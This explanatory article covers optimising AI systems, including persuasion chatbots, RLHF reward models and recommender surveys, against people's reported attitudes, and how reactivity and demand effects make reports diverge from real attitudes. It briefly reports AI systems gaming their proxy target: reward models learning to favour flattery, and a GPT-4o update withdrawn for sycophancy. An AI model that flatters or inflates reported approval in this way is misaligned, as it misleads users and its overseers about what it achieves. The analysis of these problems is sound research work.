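# Optimising AI systems against measured human attitudes, and how measurement reactivity distorts the target

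## What does it mean to optimise an AI system against measured attitudes?

Companies and researchers sometimes train an AI system, or choose among its outputs, according to what people report about their attitudes. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a tax policy, a group of people or a chatbot's reply. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they ask questions and record the answers. People who know they are being measured may answer differently than they otherwise would. An AI system that learns from those answers can therefore get better at changing what people report but not their attitudes.

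Suppose a person reads a statement about a policy and rates their agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. They discuss the policy with a chatbot for ten minutes, then rate their agreement again on the same scale, this time at 52. The chatbot's developers use the 12-point difference as the conversation's score and keep whichever version of the chatbot earns the highest scores.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a refined version of this with adults in the UK. They trained one model to predict how far a conversation would move a person's opinion, and used its predictions to steer another. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study) and sent the one with the highest predicted persuasive effect. The team measured how persuasive a chatbot was by comparing the later answers of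 a treatment group, whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, with those of a control group, who had no persuasive conversation. They did not rely on the before-and-after difference, which also includes the effect of anything else that would have shifted the second answer.

The 0–100 scale in this example is an attitude measure, a procedure that turns an attitude into a number. The learning target is the quantity that training or selection pushes an AI system to increase, here the predicted movement in opinion. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs by predicting human responses to them. Best-of-n selection means drafting n replies and sending the one that the reward model scores highest. It filters the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot.

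Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and alters the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model already trained on text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which reply each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make replies with high predicted reward more likely.

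The reward model usually rests on a simple formula for choices between two replies. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the replies, then

P(a person prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. During the last stage of training, developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. They do this because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model strongly optimised against it can exploit its flaws.

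### Three kinds of learning target

"Measured attitudes" covers three rather different things, depending on what the person is evaluating.

In persuasion work, the attitude measured is a person's opinion of a policy or some other matter outside the conversation, and the learning target is the shift in that opinion. Participants are typically paid. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, an online crowd-work platform, and instructed the chatbot to argue for a stance fixed in advance. The system therefore maximises predicted movement towards a position that someone other than the participant chose.

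In ordinary chatbot training, the measured attitude is a person's opinion of the AI's reply, given as a rating by either a paid annotator or a user of the chatbot. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common formats: a score from 1 to 5 for a single reply, a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or a thumbs-up button. Some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then recorded only which reply was preferred. The preferred reply may be incorrect, since the annotator only has to think it better than the alternative shown. Training maximises the approval that a reward model predicts.

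Developers can train a model directly on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

A system can fit such ratings well without serving the people who give them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, used one pool of annotators both to train its models and to judge the results. The paper calls this "perilous". Good scores showed that the models had fitted the annotators' judgements, but not that those judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

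The remaining kind of target comes from satisfaction surveys on a platform. A video service surveys some of its users, trains a model on their answers, and uses the model's predictions to help decide what everyone sees. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey for most videos, so the company trained a model to predict the answers they would have given. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos on Facebook. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey question is "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers.

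Platforms rarely optimise for survey responses alone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that this would be hard, because surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than records of what people click and watch. Liking a video is also different from being satisfied with the service. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) found that asking people about individual items can help a platform keep its users, but that changes in ranking seldom have large enough effects to move broader attitude measures such as user satisfaction. A platform could therefore raise its predicted survey scores for individual items considerably without changing its users' opinion of the platform.

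Some survey targets are borderline under this definition. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta's users whether they intended to come back, which is more a question about an intention than an evaluation. Reading the answer as a fact about the person raises much the same problem as it does for an evaluation.

### What an answer contains

One equation is enough to describe what can go wrong with all of these targets. Write a person's answer as

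Y = A + R + E.

Y is the number the person gives. A is the attitude, expressed on the same scale. R is reactivity, the amount by which the answer departs from the attitude because someone is measuring it. E is random error, such as a slip of the finger on the slider, a misread word or a passing mood.

Now take a study that assigns people at random to a treatment group, which talks to the chatbot, and a control group, which does not. Subtracting the control group's average answer from the treatment group's gives

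measured effect = (difference in average A) + (difference in average R) + (difference in average E).

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the outset, apart from chance, so the difference in A is the change in attitude that the chatbot caused. Errors unrelated to the treatment average out as the groups grow. The measured effect is then the change in A plus the change in R, and we can't separate the two from the answers alone.

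Suppose the average attitude in the control group is 50 and the chatbot raises it to 56 in the treatment group, a true change of 6 points. Treated respondents also add 3 points to their answers out of politeness, because the chatbot was courteous and plainly arguing for the policy. The measured effect is then 9 points, 50% larger than the true change. If both groups add 3 points, perhaps because people like to sound agreeable in surveys, the additions cancel and the measured effect is 6 points.

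| | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attitude (A) | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Answer if only treated respondents add 3 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Answer if both groups add 3 | 53 | 59 | 6 |

Shared reactivity is the same in both groups and cancels when researchers compare them, while treatment-dependent reactivity differs between the groups and counts as part of the measured effect. Health researchers make the same distinction. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* that reactions to measurement do not by themselves bias a trial's result. Bias arises, for instance, when researchers measure one group more than the other, or when the measurement makes people more receptive to the treatment.

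The cancellation can fail on bounded scales. French and colleagues describe ceiling effects, in which measurement raises scores and leaves the treatment less room to raise them further. Suppose attitudes on a scale that ends at 100 average 92 in the control group and 98 in the treatment group, and measurement would add 3 points to everyone's score. The control group can reach 95, but the treatment group stops at 100. If everyone is close to their group's average, a true difference of 6 points shows up as about 5. Shared reactivity can hide an effect in this way, but it cannot create one where none exists.

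Most reward models have no control group to subtract. They compare outputs with each other, so reactivity matters when it differs between outputs. The predicted choice between two replies depends on the difference between their scores, r₁ − r₂. If annotators are generous to every reply and add the same amount c to both scores, then (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) is still r₁ − r₂, and the predicted choice doesn't change. If they are generous only to the reply that flatters them, the difference changes and the reward model learns to favour flattery. Similarly, in best-of-n selection, a constant bonus doesn't affect the ranking of the candidates, but a bonus that only some candidates receive can change which one the chatbot sends. Treatment-dependent reactivity, in the broad sense that includes differences between AI outputs, is therefore the kind to worry about, because a point of it raises the learning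 target as much as a point of real attitude change.

### Measurement reactivity

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring people changes their answers, attitudes or behaviour. The idea usually traces back to the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s at a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where workers seemed to change how they worked because researchers were watching them. That interpretation is contested. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, note that the term "Hawthorne effect" entered the research literature only in the 1950s and that, despite its popularity, few studies have examined how large the effect is or what it consists of.

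Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley made the idea more exact in a 1963 chapter on experimental design that became a standard text. They separated two problems with testing people before a treatment. Taking a test can change people's scores on the next one, even without the treatment. A pretest can also make people more or less sensitive to the treatment, so that the result holds only for people who took the pretest. A control group that takes the same tests accounts for the change in scores but not the change in sensitivity.

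Reactivity and random error both make answers depart from attitudes, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with 1,000 people in each group estimates the effect with a standard error of about 1.1 points, and one with 100,000 in each group has a standard error of about 0.11. Three points of politeness in the treatment group would bias both estimates by three points, so the larger study would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Careless answering is harder to classify. People who pick options at random mostly add to E, but *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also describes respondents who tire of repeated surveys and give the same answer to every question, which is hardly random.

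Bad wording is a different problem from reactivity, and rewriting the question can fix it. For example, "Do you support cheaper and cleaner buses?" combines two questions, so someone who wants only cheaper fares has no good answer. Reactivity can persist even when the wording is perfect, because respondents know that someone will receive their answers and may have an idea of what that person hopes to hear.

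Stone and colleagues separate reactivity that changes a person's actual state from reactivity that changes only the report of it, a distinction that concerns both A and R. Someone who has to rate a policy may think about it properly for the first time and come to like it more. That change belongs in A, even though a survey question caused it. Something similar may happen to paid annotators, and Lambert lists whether repeatedly labelling replies shifts their own preferences among the field's open questions. Stone and colleagues observe that most studies cannot tell a changed state from a changed report, because this requires an objective measure of the state, which researchers seldom have for people's inner states.

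## When is an attitude change real and not only reported?

The equation Y = A + R + E assumes that a person has an attitude, A, which their answer can misreport. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes exist and what they would be. Without a view on this, it is hard to say what it would mean for a chatbot to change someone's answer but not their attitude.

Nadia, an invented respondent, rates her support for a fuel tax at 40 out of 100. She talks to a chatbot that argues for the tax, then rates her support at 55. Has she changed her mind?

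### An attitude as a hidden state

Nadia may have some level of support for the tax whether or not anyone asks about it, and her answers may measure that level with error. Psychologists call a hidden quantity like this a latent variable. They usually estimate it from the answers to several questions, assuming that it influences all of them.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that it makes sense to say a measurement may be wrong only if the latent variable exists independently of the measurement. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, but the psychologist allows that Jane may really be more intelligent. This assumes that there is a true order, which the scores may not match. Someone who thinks that intelligence is nothing more than a test score can't allow for this mistake, and also has to accept that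 every new set of questions measures a different thing.

If attitudes are hidden states, the conversation changed Nadia's attitude if it changed the hidden level. If the level stayed at 40 and something else, such as politeness, raised the number she gave, only her answer changed. A change in the level should also affect her answers to other questions about the tax, because the level influences all of them.

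A model that fits the answers well doesn't prove that there is a hidden state behind them. Borsboom and colleagues point out that people can toss coins, record the results as test answers, and get data that perfectly fit a standard latent-variable model. These models describe differences between people, so they can support the claim that people with more favourable attitudes give higher answers, but they don't show that the same variable operates within any one person. The paper imagines Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13, and "intelligence" isn't one of these steps.

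A randomised experiment stays within this limit because it compares groups. A claim about what happened inside Nadia would require measuring her repeatedly. The restriction is disputed. Weinberger has argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the person. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

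### An attitude as a judgment made on the spot

People's answers to political questions are much less stable than they would be if people were reporting an underlying level of support. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. Only around 13 in 20 people took the same side of a typical issue from one round to the next, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20. People's first and second answers also predicted their third answers equally well. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the second answers would have predicted better.

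Converse suggested that some people had fixed opinions and the others had none and answered more or less at random, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. If a share p of people have fixed opinions and the rest in effect toss a coin, the share who take the same side twice is p + (1 − p)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives p = 0.3, so 70% of respondents would have had no opinion on the typical issue.

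The same pattern would appear if people held steady opinions that the questions measured badly, because independent errors weaken the correlation between any two answers equally, however far apart in time they are. Schwarz and Bohner's *The Construction of Attitudes* (2001) describes two ways researchers explain unstable answers. Some attribute them to measurement error around a stable attitude. Others conclude that respondents construct a judgment when asked, using whatever information comes to mind.

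Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have conflicting ideas about most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose Nadia knows four reasons to support the fuel tax and six to oppose it. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, her answer will average 40. If the chatbot makes each favourable reason nearly twice as likely to come to mind as each of the others, the average rises to 55, although she has learned nothing new. A month later the effect may have worn off. The theory may not describe every attitude, and Zaller has since acknowledged that the fuller model in his 1992 book overlooks some that are harder to shape.

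Research on choices provides similar evidence. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently when asked in equivalent ways. People who rate AI replies aren't always consistent either.

Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, goes furthest, proposing that people don't have attitudes, only judgments they form as needed. Even fast, automatic reactions depend on context, though psychologists once hoped that tests based on them would get past this problem by leaving people little chance to adjust their answers. In one experiment, the same photographs of Black faces drew more negative automatic responses with a city street in the background than with a church.

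Strong attitudes make people harder to persuade, but experiments haven't found that they make people's answers less sensitive to the way survey questions are presented. Schwarz's explanation is that people examine a persuader's arguments critically, but treat the thoughts that a survey question brings to mind as their own.

Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, takes a middle position, treating an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. Some links are strong enough for the evaluation to come to mind automatically, but when the link is weak, the person has to work out more of the evaluation on the spot.

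### An attitude as a pattern of living

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) offers a different account: "To have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way." Someone who values their marriage is disposed to say so, but also to work through tensions, to compromise on their career and to be alarmed if their spouse seems to be losing interest. Saying so is a small part of the pattern. Supporting a fuel tax might include feeling pleased when a party adopts the policy, being more willing to vote for that party, and finding the arguments against the tax less convincing than before.

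If attitudes are patterns like this, Nadia's higher answer is itself a small change in attitude, but the rest of the pattern may have only partly followed. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a professor who sincerely maintains that people of all races are equally beautiful, but whose spontaneous reactions favour white people. He says she "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful. In the earlier *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he argues that a sincere judgment can diverge from what a person is generally disposed to do. Nadia could therefore give her new answer sincerely and still live as she did before.

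### Is there anything to distort?

If Schwarz is right, worrying about distorted answers may seem confused. Nadia made one judgment before the conversation and another after it, and neither misreports an underlying attitude, because there isn't one. Her judgments are all there is to change, so a chatbot that learns to raise people's answers is not just changing what they report.

Schwarz quotes a reply from the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken, who defend the idea that attitudes endure. They say he confuses variation in people's responses with variation in the attitude, when the responses may vary around a stable average. Schwarz answers that people would also produce a stable average if they kept drawing on similar information, and he thinks no experiment could decide between the two explanations.

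Some answers predict later choices better than others, and this practical distinction doesn't depend on who wins the argument. According to Schwarz, a 1969 review concluded that the correlation between reported attitudes and behaviour was rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Later reviews put it at around 0.40 once they allowed for the conditions that strengthen or weaken the link. Squaring 0.30 and 0.40 gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the answers account for, 9% and 16%. Even the higher figure is modest, but it is more than one would expect if people made up their answers afresh each time with no connection to anything else.

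Schwarz's explanation is that an answer predicts a later choice when the person has similar things in mind both times. When people had already tried some puzzles, their ratings better predicted how long they would later spend on each one. By contrast, what people say about condoms in a research office is a poor guide to what they do in a romantic encounter.

This suggests that all sides can read A as the evaluation Nadia would tend to make across the situations that matter, such as voting, filling up her car or arguing with a friend, and R as whatever is peculiar to being measured. This reading works whether the tendency comes from a hidden state, a series of similar judgments or a broad set of dispositions. Someone still has to decide which situations matter, and a campaign that wants votes will choose different ones from a video service that wants satisfied viewers.

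### Four tests of a real change

This reading of A leads to four tests, all of which check whether the change appears outside the situation in which the chatbot was scored.

The first test is whether the change lasts. If Nadia answered 55 because the favourable arguments were fresh in her mind, or because she had just had a pleasant conversation, her answer should fall back once those influences fade. But a real change can also be brief, because people forget what convinced them and new events can change their minds again. Nadia might have kept her new opinion if fuel prices hadn't jumped the following week. A change that isn't real can also pass the test, because she may remember her earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent.

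The change should also appear when the question is worded differently or someone else asks it. If Nadia has become more favourable to the tax itself, her support shouldn't depend on one sentence or on wanting to please one research team. But even a small change in wording can alter what people think they are judging. "A tax on fuel" may make her think of the climate, while "higher petrol prices" may make her think of her drive to work, so a real change in her view of the tax may not show up when a pollster asks about petrol prices. Researchers should ideally try several wordings that keep the policy and its consequences the same.

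Another test is whether the change shows in choices that require a sacrifice, such as whether Nadia gives away money or an evening, rather than only in a slider she can move 15 points with no sacrifice. Real changes often fail this test. She may have no chance to vote on the tax, no money to spare or a family who would disapprove, and Schwarz notes that behaviour follows attitudes less closely when the sacrifice involved and other people's reactions matter more. The change may also be too small to affect her decision. If Nadia donates only to causes that she would rate at 80 or more, a rise from 40 to 55 won't produce a donation. A real change is less likely to fail the test if researchers look at several kinds of behaviour and choose ones that closely match the question.

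Finally, the change should be present when no one connected with the treatment is asking. This is stricter than using a new interviewer, whom Nadia may guess belongs to the same study. Researchers would have to look at what she does when she has no reason to think of the chatbot's developers, for instance when a neighbour brings round a petition. They can miss a real change if the subject never comes up, or if she keeps quiet among friends who hate the tax. As Schwitzgebel stresses, dispositions show only when nothing interferes. The test can also come too late to show what the chatbot did, because people sometimes come to believe what they have said, and a polite answer may have become sincere by then.

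### Applying the tests to Nadia

The table shows two sets of results that Nadia might produce in the month after the conversation. In both, she answered 55 immediately after the conversation.

| Test | Her attitude changed | Only her answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers repeat their question after a month | 51 | 42 |
| A polling firm that she doesn't link to the study words it differently | 53 | 41 |
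| She may give part of a £10 bonus to a campaign for the tax | Gives £3 | Gives nothing |
| A neighbour asks her to sign a petition for the tax | Signs | Declines |

Real results would probably be less tidy. She might answer 51 and 53 but give nothing and not sign. Her refusals count against a real change if she usually gives a few pounds and signs for other policies she rates in the low fifties, but they are weak evidence if she never does either. On Schwitzgebel's account, she may have changed only in part, with her considered opinion moving further than her willingness to act on it. An answer of 55 to the researchers and 41 to the polling firm in the same week would be more worrying, provided that the two questions were about the same thing.

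Even a full set of passes wouldn't prove that the chatbot changed Nadia's mind, because her answers also vary by chance from one occasion to the next. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 points. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2), and if the errors follow a normal distribution, her answer would rise by 15 points or more about one time in seven even if she talked to no one. She might also have signed the petition without the chatbot.

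Researchers can get around this by applying the tests to randomly assigned groups. If 30% of 1,000 people who talked to the chatbot sign the petition, compared with 25% of 1,000 people who did not talk to it, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The chatbot probably changed what some people do, although researchers can't tell whether Nadia is one of them.

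## Do respondents give the answers they think are wanted?

Large, randomly assigned groups limit the effect of chance, but they don't help if treated respondents say what they think the researchers hope to hear. Nadia has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a fuel tax, so she can easily guess which answer would count as a success. If she adds a few points for that reason, her answer contains a demand effect, a change that comes from inferring which answer the researcher or the system favours. People in the control group never used the chatbot, so they have much less information to guess from.

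### From a guess to an answer

Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis, noticed how much people will put up with once they have agreed to take part in an experiment. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes a task in which participants tore up paper for hours, although nobody gave them a reason. Orne thought participants want to be useful and assume that a competent researcher wouldn't ask for something pointless.

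In 1962 Orne defined "demand characteristics" as the cues that convey a hypothesis to participants. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, list his examples, which include campus rumours, the recruitment material, the laboratory and the person running the session. Repeating a question is also a cue. Orne wrote that when a test is given both before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". In a chatbot study with a control group, both groups may notice the repetition, but only the people who talked to the chatbot learn which direction the change should take.

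Corneille and Lush separate what respondents think the hypothesis is from what they want to do about it. Respondents may guess the hypothesis correctly, guess wrongly or have no idea, and they may want to help or to assert their independence. If they guess wrongly, those trying to help can work against the hypothesis and those trying to resist can end up supporting it. Demand effects can therefore shrink a measured effect as well as inflate it.

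Respondents also differ in how they produce the wanted answer. Some fake it, choosing a higher number without changing their opinion. Others come to feel the attitude by imagining it, much as people feel real fear during a film, and some do this without noticing. In a 1966 experiment, Juhasz and Sarbin asked people whether distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

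Sincerity is therefore a poor test of whether a demand effect has occurred. Nadia might talk herself into liking the tax during the study, then return to her old view when she next buys petrol. If A is the evaluation she would tend to make across the situations that matter, her temporary enthusiasm is part of R, even though it is sincere.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put the guess and the motive into a small model. A participant chooses the action a that maximises

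U = v(a) + φ·b·a.

Here v(a) is the value of the action to the participant for its own sake, φ is the strength of the wish to please the researcher, and b is the participant's belief about what the researcher wants. It runs from −1, for someone certain that the researcher wants a low value, to 1, for someone certain that the researcher wants a high one. For a survey answer, it is natural to suppose that v(a) is highest when the answer matches the attitude A. If v(a) = −k(a − A)²/2, where k measures how much the person minds misreporting, the best answer is A + φb/k. Reactivity is then

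R = φb/k.

This shift is zero if the person has no idea what the researcher wants, or doesn't care. If φ/k is 6 points and treated respondents are fairly sure that the researcher wants a high answer (b = 0.5), they add 3 points to their answers, while control respondents with no idea (b = 0) add nothing. Random assignment can't remove this 3-point difference, because the treatment creates the belief.

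De Quidt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another. Suppose a participant would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. But the participant infers that the experimenter wants generosity when the recipient knows and selfishness when the recipient doesn't, so he gives $5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The experimenter would measure a $5 effect of the recipient's knowledge, when the true effect is zero.

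### Social desirability bias

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, and it can shift answers in the opposite direction from a demand effect. Suppose Nadia believes that decent people support climate policies, but the chatbot has argued against the fuel tax. Her wish to look decent raises her rating of the tax, while her wish to help the researchers lowers it.

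The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding the hypothesis doesn't help respondents who are embarrassed by their own opinions. An anonymous questionnaire may reduce their embarrassment, but they may still be able to guess the hypothesis.

Social desirability bias is more likely to cancel out when groups are compared, since everyone answers the same question and knows roughly which answers are respectable. It no longer cancels out if the chatbot changes which answers seem respectable, for instance by telling Nadia that most of her neighbours support the tax. She might then report more support to fit in, whatever she thinks the researchers want.

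### Asking people what they guessed

Researchers often end a study by asking participants what they thought it was about, so that they can exclude anyone who guessed. This works badly. Corneille and Lush report that Nichols and Maner (2008) told participants the hypothesis at the start of a study, and that none of them admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards. Participants who want to be good subjects may think the researcher would prefer them to seem naive.

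Asking participants whether they guessed an experiment's purpose can also lead them to say that they did. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists paired nonsense syllables with pleasant or unpleasant words and found that people then preferred the syllables from the pleasant pairs. Page (1969) questioned participants with a 17-item form and found the effect only among those who had noticed the pairings and worked out their purpose. He concluded that the new attitudes were entirely artefacts of demand. Staats, who had helped to develop the original experiment, replied that such a thorough questionnaire practically required people to say they had seen through the experiment.

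Another check is to describe the treatment and control conditions to people who don't take part, and ask what they would expect to happen in each. If their expectations differ between the conditions, the experiment has changed what people expect as well as anything else it changed. This shows only that demand could explain a result. To measure how much demand matters, researchers have to vary what participants believe.

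### Bounding an effect with deliberate demand

De Quidt and colleagues deliberately increase the pressure to give the wanted answer by telling some randomly chosen participants that they expect a higher response than usual and others that they expect a lower one. The weak version of the message reads "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" do more, or less, than they normally would. This is honest because the researchers do expect the message to have that effect. The strong version tells participants that they "will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than usual.

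Suppose researchers add messages like these to the fuel tax study, just before the final question, and get these average answers:

| | Message asks for lower answers | Message asks for higher answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 58 | 61 |
| Control group | 49 | 52 |

If the true average without any demand effect lies between the two figures in each row, the chatbot raised support by at least 6 points (the lowest treatment average minus the highest control average, 58 − 52) and at most 12 (61 − 49), ignoring sampling error. Politeness might therefore explain some of a measured effect of 9 or 10 points, but not all of it.

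Researchers who want a single figure can compare people who received the same message. Both comparisons here give 9 points (58 − 49 and 61 − 52). A message can give everyone the same belief about what the researchers want, so that the demand effects cancel. The effects cancel fully only if the message leaves no doubt about what the researchers want and both groups respond to it by the same amount.

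The bounds rest on two main assumptions. One is that, on average, people move in the requested direction or stay put. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people play a game twice, the second time with a strong message. About 65% moved as asked, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. A few defiers do little harm to the bounds, but there may be more of them among people who have just listened to ten minutes of argument for a policy they dislike.

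The true average must also lie between the answers that the two messages produce, which requires the messages to be at least as informative as the cues people already have. Suppose the treatment group's true average is 54, but the obvious purpose of the conversation raises its average answer to 60. A mild message asking for lower answers might reduce that only to 58. If the control group's true average is 50, the chatbot's true effect is 4 points, and the bounds of 6 to 12 exclude it. A researcher could not detect this error from the four averages.

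The method can also fail if people who are used to deception in experiments ignore the message, or if the message changes the attitude itself. Respondents might, for example, take "we expect lower support" as a hint that something is wrong with the tax.

### What happens when researchers reveal their expectations

De Quidt and colleagues tested their messages on about 19,000 people in seven online experiments, using eleven standard economics tasks, mostly games about sharing, trusting or investing money. With the weak messages, the gap between people asked for more and people asked for less averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was too small to distinguish from zero. With the strong messages, the gap averaged about 0.6 standard deviations and reached 1.06 in one task.

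One of the tasks had a treatment and a control group. People alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points. The estimated effect of pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak messages, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please couldn't explain why paid people pressed more.

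Political scientists have studied this in survey questions, which are closer to the chatbot case. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One tested whether people are more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading an article that stresses free speech. Another tested whether people are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it is a democracy. In every survey, the researchers explicitly told some randomly chosen respondents what they expected to find. In the first survey they gave others only a hint, and in the second they gave different groups opposite predictions about the same experiment.

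The question was whether an experiment's effect grew when respondents knew the hypothesis. In symbols, Mummolo and Peterson estimated

(treatment − control, with information) − (treatment − control, without information).

If respondents tried to confirm the hypothesis, telling them what it was would increase the treatment effect in the predicted direction. It didn't reliably do so in any of the experiments, although some respondents had taken in the information. Among those who weren't told, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another.

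In three of the surveys the researchers also offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points. It increased the effect in an experiment about welfare by 5 points, a borderline result. Respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics didn't detectably change their answers even when offered the bonus.

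*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, the platform Hackenburg and colleagues used for their chatbot study. Participants played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. Revealing the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

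*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* is less reassuring. It combines 252 estimates from 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effect in a new study might range much more widely, from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. If the true effects are normally distributed with the estimated spread, about a quarter of them move responses away from the hypothesis.

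### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much respondents had to work out. De Quidt and colleagues told participants exactly what to do, such as give more money. Mummolo and Peterson told respondents a hypothesis about a comparison, for instance that people will support welfare restrictions more when a recipient sounds lazy than when he sounds unlucky. Many respondents who read about the unlucky man won't bother to work out that other people are reading about a lazy one, and that the helpful answer is therefore to support restrictions less.

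The two studies also tested contrasts of different sizes. De Quidt and colleagues compared people pushed towards higher answers with people pushed towards lower ones, whereas Woodley and colleagues compared people who knew the hypothesis with people who had been told nothing. If opposite messages have equal and opposite effects, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between them means that each moves people by only about 0.065. An effect that small would be hard to detect with Woodley and colleagues' sample. If they split their participants evenly among the experiments and between the two conditions, each comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations.

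A null result is also ambiguous when people can work out the purpose for themselves. Telling them the hypothesis then adds little, so their answers won't change much even if the demand effect was already large. Mummolo and Peterson tried to address this by looking at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first experiment in their survey without help. In the next experiment, the treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among these people than among the others, but the standard error was 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. It fell to 1 point when the comparison also included people who had received information.

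The Qualtrics respondents in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys absorbed less of the information than the Mechanical Turk workers did, which may be why the bonus had no effect on them. But de Quidt and colleagues found that a representative online panel responded to their messages about as strongly as Mechanical Turk workers did, even though roughly 65% of the panel failed an attention check, compared with only 10% of the workers. Within the panel, attentive people responded more.

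It also isn't clear that people are more obliging when they lose nothing by it, as the formula for R suggests they should be. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, people making hypothetical choices responded to the messages about as much as people playing for real money. But in the key-pressing task, the strong messages had around 3.5 times as much effect on unpaid participants as on those who earned a cent per 100 points. This is a little worrying for attitude surveys, where respondents lose nothing by moving a slider.

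### When only the treatment group knows the purpose

Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring result depends on features of ordinary survey experiments that conversations with persuasive chatbots lack. Their respondents saw one version of a short text inside a longer questionnaire and had to infer what the researchers were comparing. Nadia can tell that a higher number is the helpful answer without knowing about the control group, because the chatbot argued for the tax. The conversation is also hard to mistake for background material. It restores some of the personal contact that Mummolo and Peterson say online surveys remove, so people may answer out of politeness to the chatbot.

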